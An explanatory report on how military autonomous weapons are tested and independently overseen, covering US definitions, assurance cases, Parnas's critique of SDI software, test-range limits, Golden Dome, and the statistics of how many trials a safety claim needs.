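# Testing military autonomous systems and overseeing them independently

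## What is tested, who tests it and what makes oversight independent

Military autonomous systems are aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and munitions that carry out a task without a person controlling them from moment to moment. Some carry supplies or keep watch, and some carry weapons. Before an armed force relies on one, testers have to find out whether it does its job and how often it might harm the wrong people, and officials have to decide whether the results are good enough. Organisations that want the system or sell it do much of this work, so it is hard to judge the results without knowing who ran the tests.

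### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The most often cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US policy and defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, this arguably includes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could already find, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after launch to a target that a person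 has identified.

Both definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a purely mechanical device can qualify, and that missile interceptors have qualified for decades. An older air-defence system on a ship may follow fixed rules, such as firing when a radar track is closing faster than a set speed on a course that meets the ship. Once a sailor switches it on, it selects targets without further input and without any machine learning.

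The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as a means of getting the task done. Machine learning is a kind of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The distinction between autonomy and AI matters to testers because they can test an AI component alone, such as by counting how often an image classifier confuses a tug with a patrol craft, but then have to test it again inside the complete system, on a mission. Even if the classifier scores well, the boat that carries it can still perform badly because spray covers the camera or the steering software reacts too late.

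The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons get extra scrutiny, and governments have not always agreed on it. Lundgren and Wood note that, until recently, the British Ministry of Defence used the word only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that Britain could say it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems that is close to the American one.

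### A drone boat, from requirement to fielding

Suppose the US Navy wants a small uncrewed boat, armed with a gun and short-range missiles, to guard a strait against fast attack craft. If an officer ashore picks out a particular flotilla and the boat pursues those vessels, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer sends it to a patrol area with permission to attack any craft of a certain model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, because under the Department of Defense directive a type of target does not count as a specific group. The same boat and software can do both. The boundary can also shift during a mission if the flotilla scatters. Just Security describes a similar case in which a tank formation scatters before the drones sent against it arrive, which leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

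Navy staff start by writing a requirement that sets out what the boat must do, in what seas, against which threats and how reliably. The staff want the boat, and the companies that hope to build it want targets they can meet. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. A tester can't use "Identify hostile craft" until somebody has settled what counts as hostile, at what distance the boat must identify it and how many mistakes are acceptable. Pentagon rules involve developmental testers at this stage so that they can object to such wording, but testers have often had little part in this stage for traditional weapons.

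A company then builds the boat and tests it first. It knows the machine better than anyone else, but its payments and next contract depend on good results. Developmental testing overlaps with the company's own work. Government test teams look for faults and check the boat against its specifications, usually with the company's engineers on hand to explain and repair. Failures at this stage are useful because they show the engineers what to fix. The programme office, the navy team that manages the purchase, has mixed interests. It needs to hear of faults early, but it is also responsible for cost and schedule, and a late discovery threatens both. Above the services, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and assesses the risk of failure.

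Operational testing examines whether ordinary sailors can use the boat to do its mission in conditions as close to combat as possible. The navy's own test force runs the trials, with other crews playing an enemy who jams the radio link and sends out decoys. The test force's officers do not work for the programme manager, but they belong to the service that asked for the boat. For major programmes and others it oversees, the Pentagon's operational test office must approve the test plan, and it evaluates the results independently. Congress created that office in 1983. It is outside the navy and reports to the Secretary and to Congress.

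Fielding a weapon means making it available for real operations rather than trials and exercises. A purely semi-autonomous boat goes through the ordinary purchasing channels, while an autonomous one generally needs the approval of three senior Pentagon officials as well. By then, commanders in the strait want the boat immediately, officials have spent years and money on it, and the company is waiting for a production order. The crews who fish in the strait perhaps have the most to lose, but they have no part in the process.

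Real programmes don't follow this sequence so neatly. The Department of Defense guidebook encourages testers to replace it with overlapping rounds of company, developmental and operational testing, because software and enemy tactics change quickly. The engineering case for this is strong, but it complicates oversight because when the company, the programme office and the navy's testers all draw on one stream of data, an outsider finds it harder to tell who chose the test conditions and who discarded which runs.

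The American chain of authority is also changing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed systems to reach a first working capability by October 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names one office to watch for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The services would keep most of the buying. If that division holds, the office that develops the drone boat would also oversee its developmental tests, and the task force that deploys it would also run its operational tests.

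### Data, judgement and decision

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluators then judge the data against stated criteria. Finally, an authority that is usually outside the test organisation weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and time to decide whether to field the system.

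Suppose the test result is that the drone boat detects 54 of 60 mock attackers in time. The requirement was nine in ten in moderate seas, but the evaluator notices that all 60 runs took place in calm water. The evaluation is therefore that the boat meets the standard in calm water and that its performance in moderate seas is unknown. A decision-maker could accept this evaluation and either wait or send the boat to the strait anyway, because attacks there are happening now and the next rough-water trial is five months away.

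Problems arise when evaluating a weapon is mixed with deciding whether to field it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and told approvers to grant interim or time-limited approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. That is reasonable to ask of decision-makers, since troops without a defence against drones are also in danger, but it would be a bad instruction for an evaluator. If an evaluator lets urgency affect the risk estimate, the decision-maker who then weighs the risk of delay counts that urgency twice.

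MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which the two leaders of the project preparing the new command wrote, "Evidence will decide outcomes". They added that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems grow and which the Pentagon cuts. Competitions and combat do produce evidence, but somebody still has to choose what to measure, judge what the results mean and answer for the choice.

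### How sound evidence can fail to support a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and the reasoning that connects the two. Richard and colleagues worry most about the reasoning, because a programme with a clear claim and plenty of good evidence can look well assured even though nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim.

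A navy might claim that its drone boat will not fire on fishing vessels in a particular strait. Its evidence is 400 passes on a test range off California, in which hired trawlers crossed the boat's path and the boat never fired. Even if the logs are complete and nobody left out a bad run, the claim rests on an unwritten assumption that trawlers off California resemble the vessels in the strait in every way that affects whether the boat fires.

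The 400 passes do not support the original claim. Every hired trawler had a working transponder, the radio beacon that broadcasts a ship's identity, and the boat's software relied heavily on that signal to rule a vessel out as a target. In the strait, many crews fish from open skiffs that have no transponder and are about as big and as fast as the attack craft. The passes support only the narrower claim that the boat holds its fire on trawlers that broadcast their identity. Another 4,000 passes with the same trawlers would strengthen that claim but add almost no evidence for the original one.

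Richard and colleagues propose looking for such gaps by checking whether four parts of a test match real use: the version of the system, the conditions, the points sampled and the measures. The transponders are a mismatch of conditions. The company might also have updated the software after the trials, so that the navy never tested the version used in the strait. The testers might have sampled noon and midnight but not dusk. Or they might have counted only shots, and so missed a more informative run in which the boat aimed at a trawler and then lost track of it.

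Writing the reasoning down gives critics a specific claim to challenge, though it doesn't correct the reasoning. Anyone who has fished in the strait could quickly refute this claim. The navy could then hire skiffs and test again, keep the boat out of the fishing grounds, or accept the risk openly and record who accepted it.

### Four questions to ask of an overseer

A reviewer who finds a flaw in such a case also has to be free to report it. Independent oversight is scrutiny by people whose budget, careers and access to information do not depend on those they scrutinise. Few bodies fully meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask where each one falls short: who appoints and pays it, what data it can see, whether it can delay or stop the fielding of a system, and whether it can publish its findings.

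Who appoints and pays a tester matters because most pressure on testers is indirect. A company engineer whose bonus depends on the delivery date has a reason to overlook a fault, even if nobody orders it. A naval officer in the test force is more independent, but may later serve under the admirals who wanted the boat. The operational test office is inside the Pentagon but outside the navy, so it is more independent of the navy than of the Secretary.

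More independent bodies often have less access to data. The company sees everything but is the least independent body in the chain, while an outside auditor may depend on what the programme office chooses to hand over. In the trawler example, a summary that reads "400 passes, no shots fired" would satisfy almost any reader. To find the flaw, a reviewer needs the raw logs, the list of vessels, the software version and some account of how the software tells friend from foe. A supplier may regard that account as a trade secret.

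Overseers differ in how much power they have to delay a weapon. Some may be able to refuse a test plan or withhold approval the boat needs to sail, while others can only recommend. An overseer with no power to delay can be right and still have no effect. But a full veto makes the overseer share the blame for whatever happens in the strait while the boat sits in harbour, which gives it a reason of its own to yield to pressure. Commanders also have a fair complaint if it is slow.

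Publishing oversight reports lets outsiders check both the weapon and the overseer. Armed forces have a legitimate reason to resist this, because an enemy who read that an autonomous boat cannot detect skiffs at dusk could attack in skiffs at dusk. One compromise is to give the legislature a confidential report and publish a summary. If nothing is published, the public cannot tell whether the overseer found no problems or its findings were suppressed.

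The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, does not depend on the Pentagon for its appointments or money, and it published the findings of its October 2026 review of Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed only ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. GAO made two recommendations about the office that oversees the Pentagon's AI guidelines, but it had no power to hold back any of the ten projects.

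## Why a battle cannot be reproduced before it is fought

Even an auditor with the power to stop a project has to rely on test results, and no peacetime test includes a real enemy trying to defeat the weapon. The classic argument about this problem concerns missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to find one. Its planners envisioned layers of sensors and weapons, some in orbit, with computers running the battle. On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Pentagon, resigned from the initiative's panel on battle-management computing. The eight essays he sent with his letter were published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

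Parnas objected that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting this particular program, however much money the Pentagon spent on it. He did not object to weapons research itself, and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

### Parnas's six characteristics

The software had to detect launches, calculate trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. Parnas listed six characteristics that made the software untrustworthy. In three of them, the attacker decides something that the programmers need to know.

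One unknown is what the targets will look like. Programmers have to assume something about how enemy missiles appear and move, because those assumptions determine how the software recognises a target, how often it samples a sensor and what it discards as noise. The Soviet Union could change its warheads or decoys on the day of the attack, and software built on the old assumptions might then contain subtle but fatal errors.

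Another unknown is which parts of the defence will still be working. Engineers can build systems that keep working after losing components, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and unrelated, there was spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. Satellites under attack meet none of these conditions; for example, their failures are related because the same enemy is causing them.

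The attacker also determines how much work the computers must do. Each tracked object needs fresh calculations at fixed intervals, and a late calculation is useless. Engineers normally guarantee that a program meets such deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a schedule around it. Here the load depends on how many missiles and decoys arrive at once, so nobody can confidently work out the worst case.

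In other projects, programmers cope with this kind of ignorance by trial and error. Parnas reckoned that they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Two more of the characteristics he listed rule out this approach. First, nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. Even a minor change to aircraft software leads to extensive ground tests and then to flights that come close to battle conditions, and errors still turn up in combat. Without such tests, Parnas wrote, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system". Second, a missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs. Programmers have repaired other military software in the field, flying out to navy ships by helicopter and, in Vietnam, leaving debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks.

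The sixth characteristic is the number of changing parts. Most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, and separate teams would keep modifying them for years after deployment. Each modification could disrupt the software that connected them all.

### Whether a program works and whether anyone can know it

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that Parnas and his allies had no basis in computer science for the authority they claimed. In his draft notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out a reliable program merely because nobody can test it in wartime. He argued that engineers could build simulations more demanding than any real attack and mathematically prove parts of the program correct. He added that the attacker's decoys would also depend on software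 that is hard to debug, and that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack.

McCarthy's main example was AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, which worked when the company turned it on although nobody had tested it from end to end. His figures for its size were loose, at about ten million instructions in the July notes and close to 50 million lines in his *Statement on SDI* (1985), drafted in August.

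Parnas replied in an online digest, Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), that he had argued only that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged", not that nobody could write and debug such a program. Parnas is right that these are different claims. A program could be free of faults while its owners had no good reason to believe so, and an official who must decide whether to rely on a weapon can base that decision only on the reasons for believing it works.

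McCarthy's remedies have to answer that narrower claim. The proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. Proof tools are far more powerful now, so this part of his case is now weaker, as is some of his argument about sheer size. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, the program can be provably correct and still miss the warheads. The New York Times (1985) reported that the initiative's official in charge of battle management was convinced simulation could provide realistic testing. But simulation has a similar weakness wherever its designers have to guess what the enemy will do.

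The telephone example is also weaker than it looks. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology, examined it in *SDI* (1988). Telephone engineers can predict how many calls an exchange will receive in an hour, they define the signals themselves, and a dropped call does little harm. Even so, the long-distance network became highly dependable only after long use and much modification. The office concluded that there was a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, the first time a missile defence was used in a real war. Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, so its findings are not entirely independent support for his view. Officials of the initiative replied that the armed forces had already fielded Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely.

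The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, explained in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) why Minuteman is a different case. The group accepted that a strategic defence can never be tested at full scale short of war, and pointed out that the same is true of nuclear missiles. Planners trust the missiles partly because each one flies alone. If 16 of 20 test flights are on target, they can expect the same proportion in a larger attack, since one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. They can't do the same for a defence whose parts constantly depend on one another.

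The panel therefore wanted the satellites to depend on each other as little as possible, so that tests of a small group would indicate how the full system would perform. It found that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent in certain cases. Reducing this dependence is a serious reply to Parnas's objections about lost components and the number of parts, but it does not help with unknown targets. A new decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool every other interceptor with the same software, and then the success rate in earlier tests does not indicate how the system will perform.

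### Storms and opponents

Engineers often rely on things that nobody has tested at their limits. Spencer (1991), in *Re: Predicting system reliability*, observed that airliners are not tested in the most extreme turbulence, nor buildings in once-a-century winds. NASA based the space shuttle's payload limits on an emergency landing procedure that no crew had tried. Spencer suspected that people who demand a worst-case test often want to cancel the project. Engineers extrapolate from milder tests, and he thought the proper question was what sort of testing lets them do so confidently.

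Part of the reason, as Parnas explains in his essays, is that engineers cannot extrapolate from software tests as reliably as they can from tests of a wing or a steel frame. Continuous functions describe how these structures bend, so within the normal operating range a small change in load produces a small change in bending. Engineers can load a wing in a rig, check the result against their calculations and extend the curve to a gust that no pilot has met. In software, one changed digit can send a program down a different branch, so a program that handles 100 targets well may fail at 101.

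Spencer gives an example of this from software. Some widely used operating systems failed only when an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor break off its current task, arrived within a window of about a hundred nanoseconds. Extrapolating from how the computers behaved under light load would not have predicted the fault. A chip manufacturer found it by accident because its computers went from fairly quiet to extremely busy every night when a batch of jobs started.

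Discontinuity cannot fully explain the difference, because airliners now depend on software too. The other reason is that nobody chooses the gusts an airliner meets. Weather records show how often a given wind occurs, and publishing a wing's design does not change that frequency. An opponent who obtained the design would look for a load the wing could not bear.

Martin Moore wrote most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they veer towards populated areas. In Neumann's digest, he objected to Parnas that nobody could fully test that system either, because a full test would mean blowing up a missile just for the purpose, yet he judged its risk of failure acceptably low. That judgement is reasonable for a stray rocket, which follows the laws of motion and isn't designed to evade destruction, but it doesn't carry over to a missile whose designers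 have studied the defence.

Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, argued that virtually fault-free software is available to a customer who will pay for it, and that a computer can predict a ballistic missile's course from a few observations. He is right about the course, but in space a light decoy follows the same kind of path as a heavy warhead, so predicting an object's path does not show whether it is worth shooting at. According to the Eastport Study Group, re-entry into the atmosphere separates any objects that the defence has not yet told apart, but by then as little as 40 seconds may remain.

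Halpern also cited successful interceptions as evidence. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* records that in the first, in 1999, data from the test range rather than the defence's own sensors guided the interceptor close to the target, and the interceptor then steered itself. Halpern is more persuasive when he says that a country with a few missiles may not have convincing decoys, which are expensive and hard to build. If an opponent has fewer options, testers can cover a larger share of them.

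### An enemy who has seen the system

Once a weapon is in service, the enemy can study it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted an opponent's knowledge of a weapon's algorithms as a breach of security, because it lets the opponent devise ways around them. The enemy may not need to steal the code. If crews of attack craft in the strait notice that the navy's drone boat always turns towards the fastest vessel, they could send a fast, empty boat one way and attack from the other.

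Testers can ask a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to invent tricks like this. Good red teams find many weaknesses, but they can try only the tactics they think of, with the equipment they have. A test score measures how well the weapon performs against the tactics tried in testing, and a competent enemy looks for others.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) warns in its latest statement on shortfalls, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, that major adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models of them. Testers may therefore be working against an enemy whose equipment has already changed.

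### What secrecy hides from testers and critics

Much of what testers need to know about an enemy's equipment is secret, and the intelligence agencies may know only part of it. DOT&E reports that recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy radar, had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. A ship could do well against both and still be unprepared for a missile that neither model represents.

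Armed forces also need to keep their own techniques secret. If a crew uses a new jamming technique on an open range, foreign satellites or ships may record it, and the enemy can start work on a countermeasure before the first battle. Crews may therefore keep their best techniques switched off outdoors, so the trial tests a weaker version of the weapon than the one that would be used in war. DOT&E gives security as one reason some tests have to move from open ranges to a shared simulator.

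Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test resembled the expected attack. The Pentagon refused to clear the last three chapters of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study, on ways an attacker might defeat the defence. The office believed the chapters would tell an adversary nothing new and complained that the refusal "stifles rational public debate". The Pentagon is also withholding information about Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which wanted to estimate the system's cost. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the Pentagon cannot publish a list of untested attacks for critics without also giving it to attackers.

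### What a test range cannot stage

DOT&E states that the reach of American and enemy systems far exceeds the airspace available for testing, and that expanding that airspace requires coordination with the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages civilian air traffic. Long-range missiles also need corridors over land with safe places to come down. A range safety officer can calculate where a shell might land, but a drone that chooses its own route could go anywhere its fuel allows. The officer may therefore insist on a fixed boundary or a person ready to take over, and either precaution makes the test less like a real battle.

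A jammer strong enough to confuse a drone's satellite navigation can also disrupt navigation for airliners outside the range. Testers need permission to use particular frequencies at particular times, so they can't jam as freely as an enemy could. DOT&E wants more transmitters of more kinds to imitate the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. It also wants mobile receivers that record which signals were present during a test. Without that record, analysts may be unable to tell whether jamming or a software fault made a drone turn back.

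The navy and army lack realistic stand-ins for some enemy forces. The navy needs a mobile target that accurately imitates a diesel-electric submarine, and is looking into using old submarines that are about to be retired. Its supersonic target missile cannot yet fly the evasive manoeuvres of the weapons it represents. The army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy. To test shipboard lasers, the navy will also need realistic substitutes for swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats.

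Civilians are harder still to represent, because testers must not put them at risk. Testers can use dummies, empty vehicles or hired crews, but the crews have had a safety briefing and know that the shooting is not real. They won't panic, double back for a relative or run towards the weapon by mistake. The trawlers in the California trials had working transponders for much the same reason, since a responsible tester hires properly equipped boats. How a weapon behaves around frightened people is central to any claim about its safety, but it is among the hardest things to reproduce in a trial.

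Many trials are expensive because they destroy the weapon, the target or both. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes a GAO review of a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The Air Force had cut the planned test flights from seven to five, and GAO warned that one significant failure would probably keep the Air Force from completing even five within the programme's five-year limit. With so few flights, testers can hardly vary the weather, the target and the enemy's defences.

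Cheaper weapons would allow more test firings. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that a hypersonic missile now costs $50 million and that a new supplier was developing one that would cost less than $500,000. Testers could fire about a hundred of the new missiles for the price of one current missile, if they could find a range with enough room.

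### A cheap drone and a missile shield

Several of these limits do not apply to small attack drones. A test unit can fly them hundreds of times, crash dozens, and change the software between flights. They need little airspace, and soldiers with similar drones can play a fairly realistic enemy. If each drone flies alone, testers can learn something about the rest by testing a few, as the Eastport Study Group argued for missiles, although this works less well for a swarm that shares data. There is also time to fix problems, because a war fought with drones can last for months. Even large warships now receive new software between battles. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* cites an update that the navy made to Aegis combat software at sea in 2024.

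Even when a drone is cheap, its testers still face restrictions on jamming and must not endanger civilians, and the enemy still adapts. A drone that passed 300 flights against last spring's jammers may fail against this autumn's, but its operators can learn this from a few losses, correct the software and fly again. The operators of a missile shield might not get a second battle in which to apply what they learned from the first.

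Golden Dome is the current American plan closest to the one Parnas rejected, though its first stage is much more modest. The Arms Control Association reports that this stage, due by 2028, will mainly connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that a programme spokesperson declined to give further details, citing operational security.

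Much of Parnas's description fits the Golden Dome plan. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes a mix of proven and new systems from several armed services, and says nine companies are guiding development of the command network. The parts will keep changing because each missile-tracking satellite needs replacing about every five years (GAO, 2026). Planners also cannot know which satellites would survive an attack. In October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile in flight, according to The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether it hit, but similar weapons could threaten satellites.

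The lack of time is as serious as it was in 1985. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the system must make decisions without human input because there is so little time (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Michael told the senators that he hopes an interceptor in orbit could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. That would avoid much of the decoy problem but leave much less time to respond.

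The attacker could also make that deadline harder to meet by launching all its missiles from one place. The Eastport Study Group calculated that a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth from orbit. Only about 2.5 percent of the defence's orbiting weapons could therefore reach missiles rising from a single site, or roughly 25 out of 1,000.

Tests so far have examined parts of the system. The programme held two large trials in 2026, at least one of them at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, to check command software and new links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies working on orbital interceptors have passed ground tests, though they did not all have to demonstrate the same things, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Missile Defense Agency leads engineering, integration and testing for the whole shield, according to Lieutenant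 General Collins's written statement to a House committee. Two ageing ships that record missile flights over the Pacific are essential to the agency's flight tests, and DOT&E expects their replacements to be fully ready only in fiscal 2030 and 2031, after the first stage of the shield is due.

Parnas's argument is weakest against the part of the first stage meant to stop a handful of missiles from a poor state, because testers can launch a few targets at once and such an attacker has fewer ways to surprise the defense. All six of his characteristics still apply to a large attack by China or Russia. A surprise strike on national leaders is an awkward case, because the attacker might be a major power with good decoys, and a single warhead could be enough. Doubt about the outcome might still deter such an attacker, as McCarthy argued, but leaders who counted on the shield would be relying on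 performance that nobody had been able to test.

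## How many tests a safety claim needs

Most weapons are easier to test than a missile shield. Testers can give the navy's drone boat, for example, something close to its real job and repeat the trial as often as money allows. The number of trials they need depends on how rare a failure has to be. For the failures that matter most, such as an attack on a fishing crew, that number is often larger than any programme can afford.

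### Twenty hits in twenty shots

Suppose that a missile fails with the same probability, p, on every shot, and that no shot affects another. It succeeds once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 30 percent, a run of 20 successes would happen less than once in a thousand attempts, so testers who see such a run can reasonably rule that value out. Lower values are harder to rule out. Testers often stop at the value that would give a clean run a 5 percent chance, and state with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is lower. For any confidence level C, this upper limit is

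p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

When a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/n. For a missile that succeeds in 20 of 20 live shots, the exact limit is 13.9 percent. The missile may be much more reliable than that, but one that failed on about one shot in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 20.

The formula also applies to the drone boat's 400 passes off California. Even if the hired trawlers had perfectly represented the vessels in the strait, 400 passes without a shot would leave an upper limit on the wrongful attack rate of 0.75 percent, or one in 134 encounters. At that rate, a boat that met 200 fishing vessels a day would make more than one wrongful attack a day on average.

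To find how many trials a claim needs, testers solve the formula for n, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4,742 trials, because a weapon that fails too often can now pass with either one failure or none.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
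|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan for 2,995 trials with no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 4,742 trials to allow for it, they give the weapon a second chance to pass. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

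A test that permits no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon that fails on average once in 3,000 trials fails only a third as often as the requirement allows, yet it has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Its supplier could fairly ask for a longer test that permits a few failures, but someone would have to pay for the extra trials.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

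In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single computer that just met the target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They assumed that the chance of failure was the same for every input, and noted that testing would take even longer if it varied.

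Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement, using data from six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

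They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a program handles one input a month and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. Even if the drone boat seldom has to decide whether to fire, each decision depends on minutes of video and manoeuvre. Testers cannot stage that at sea in a tenth of a second, so trials that fast have to take place in simulation.

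Most claims about weapons are less demanding than one in a billion, but some are still far too demanding to prove by testing. The armed forces field explosive devices only after showing that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a threshold, typically one in a million or one in ten million, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a research institute that works for the Pentagon. Engineers show this by analysis rather than by running three million trials, which they can do because they understand how explosives respond to heat and shock. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model that predicts their outputs, so more of the evidence has to come from testing.

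*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

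Deaths will occur, however, and they increase the miles required. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Showing that the rate of reported crashes is no higher than for human drivers takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, which the fleet could cover in a month.

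Kalra and Paddock assumed that neither the cars nor the driving conditions change during the test. They also assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which Derek Jones, a software researcher, questioned in a mailing-list exchange with Strigini (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before it releases cars in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 can provide evidence only after that release, when the public has already borne the risk. Likewise, if a weapon's makers plan to gather their evidence in use, people bear the risk before the evidence exists.

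Driverless taxis have since begun to build such a record. By June 2026, the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo published these figures itself, but it based them on crash reports that the law requires, and outsiders can download the data. It still has too few miles to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone. This fits Kalra and Paddock's expectation that a company can measure common harms fairly soon, but not the rarest one, and that most of the evidence comes after release.

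### Confidence before the first trial

The main technical reply to Kalra and Paddock is that engineers already have evidence about a system before road testing begins. They have inspected the design, proved some parts correct and seen how similar machines behaved. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much road testing this earlier evidence can replace.

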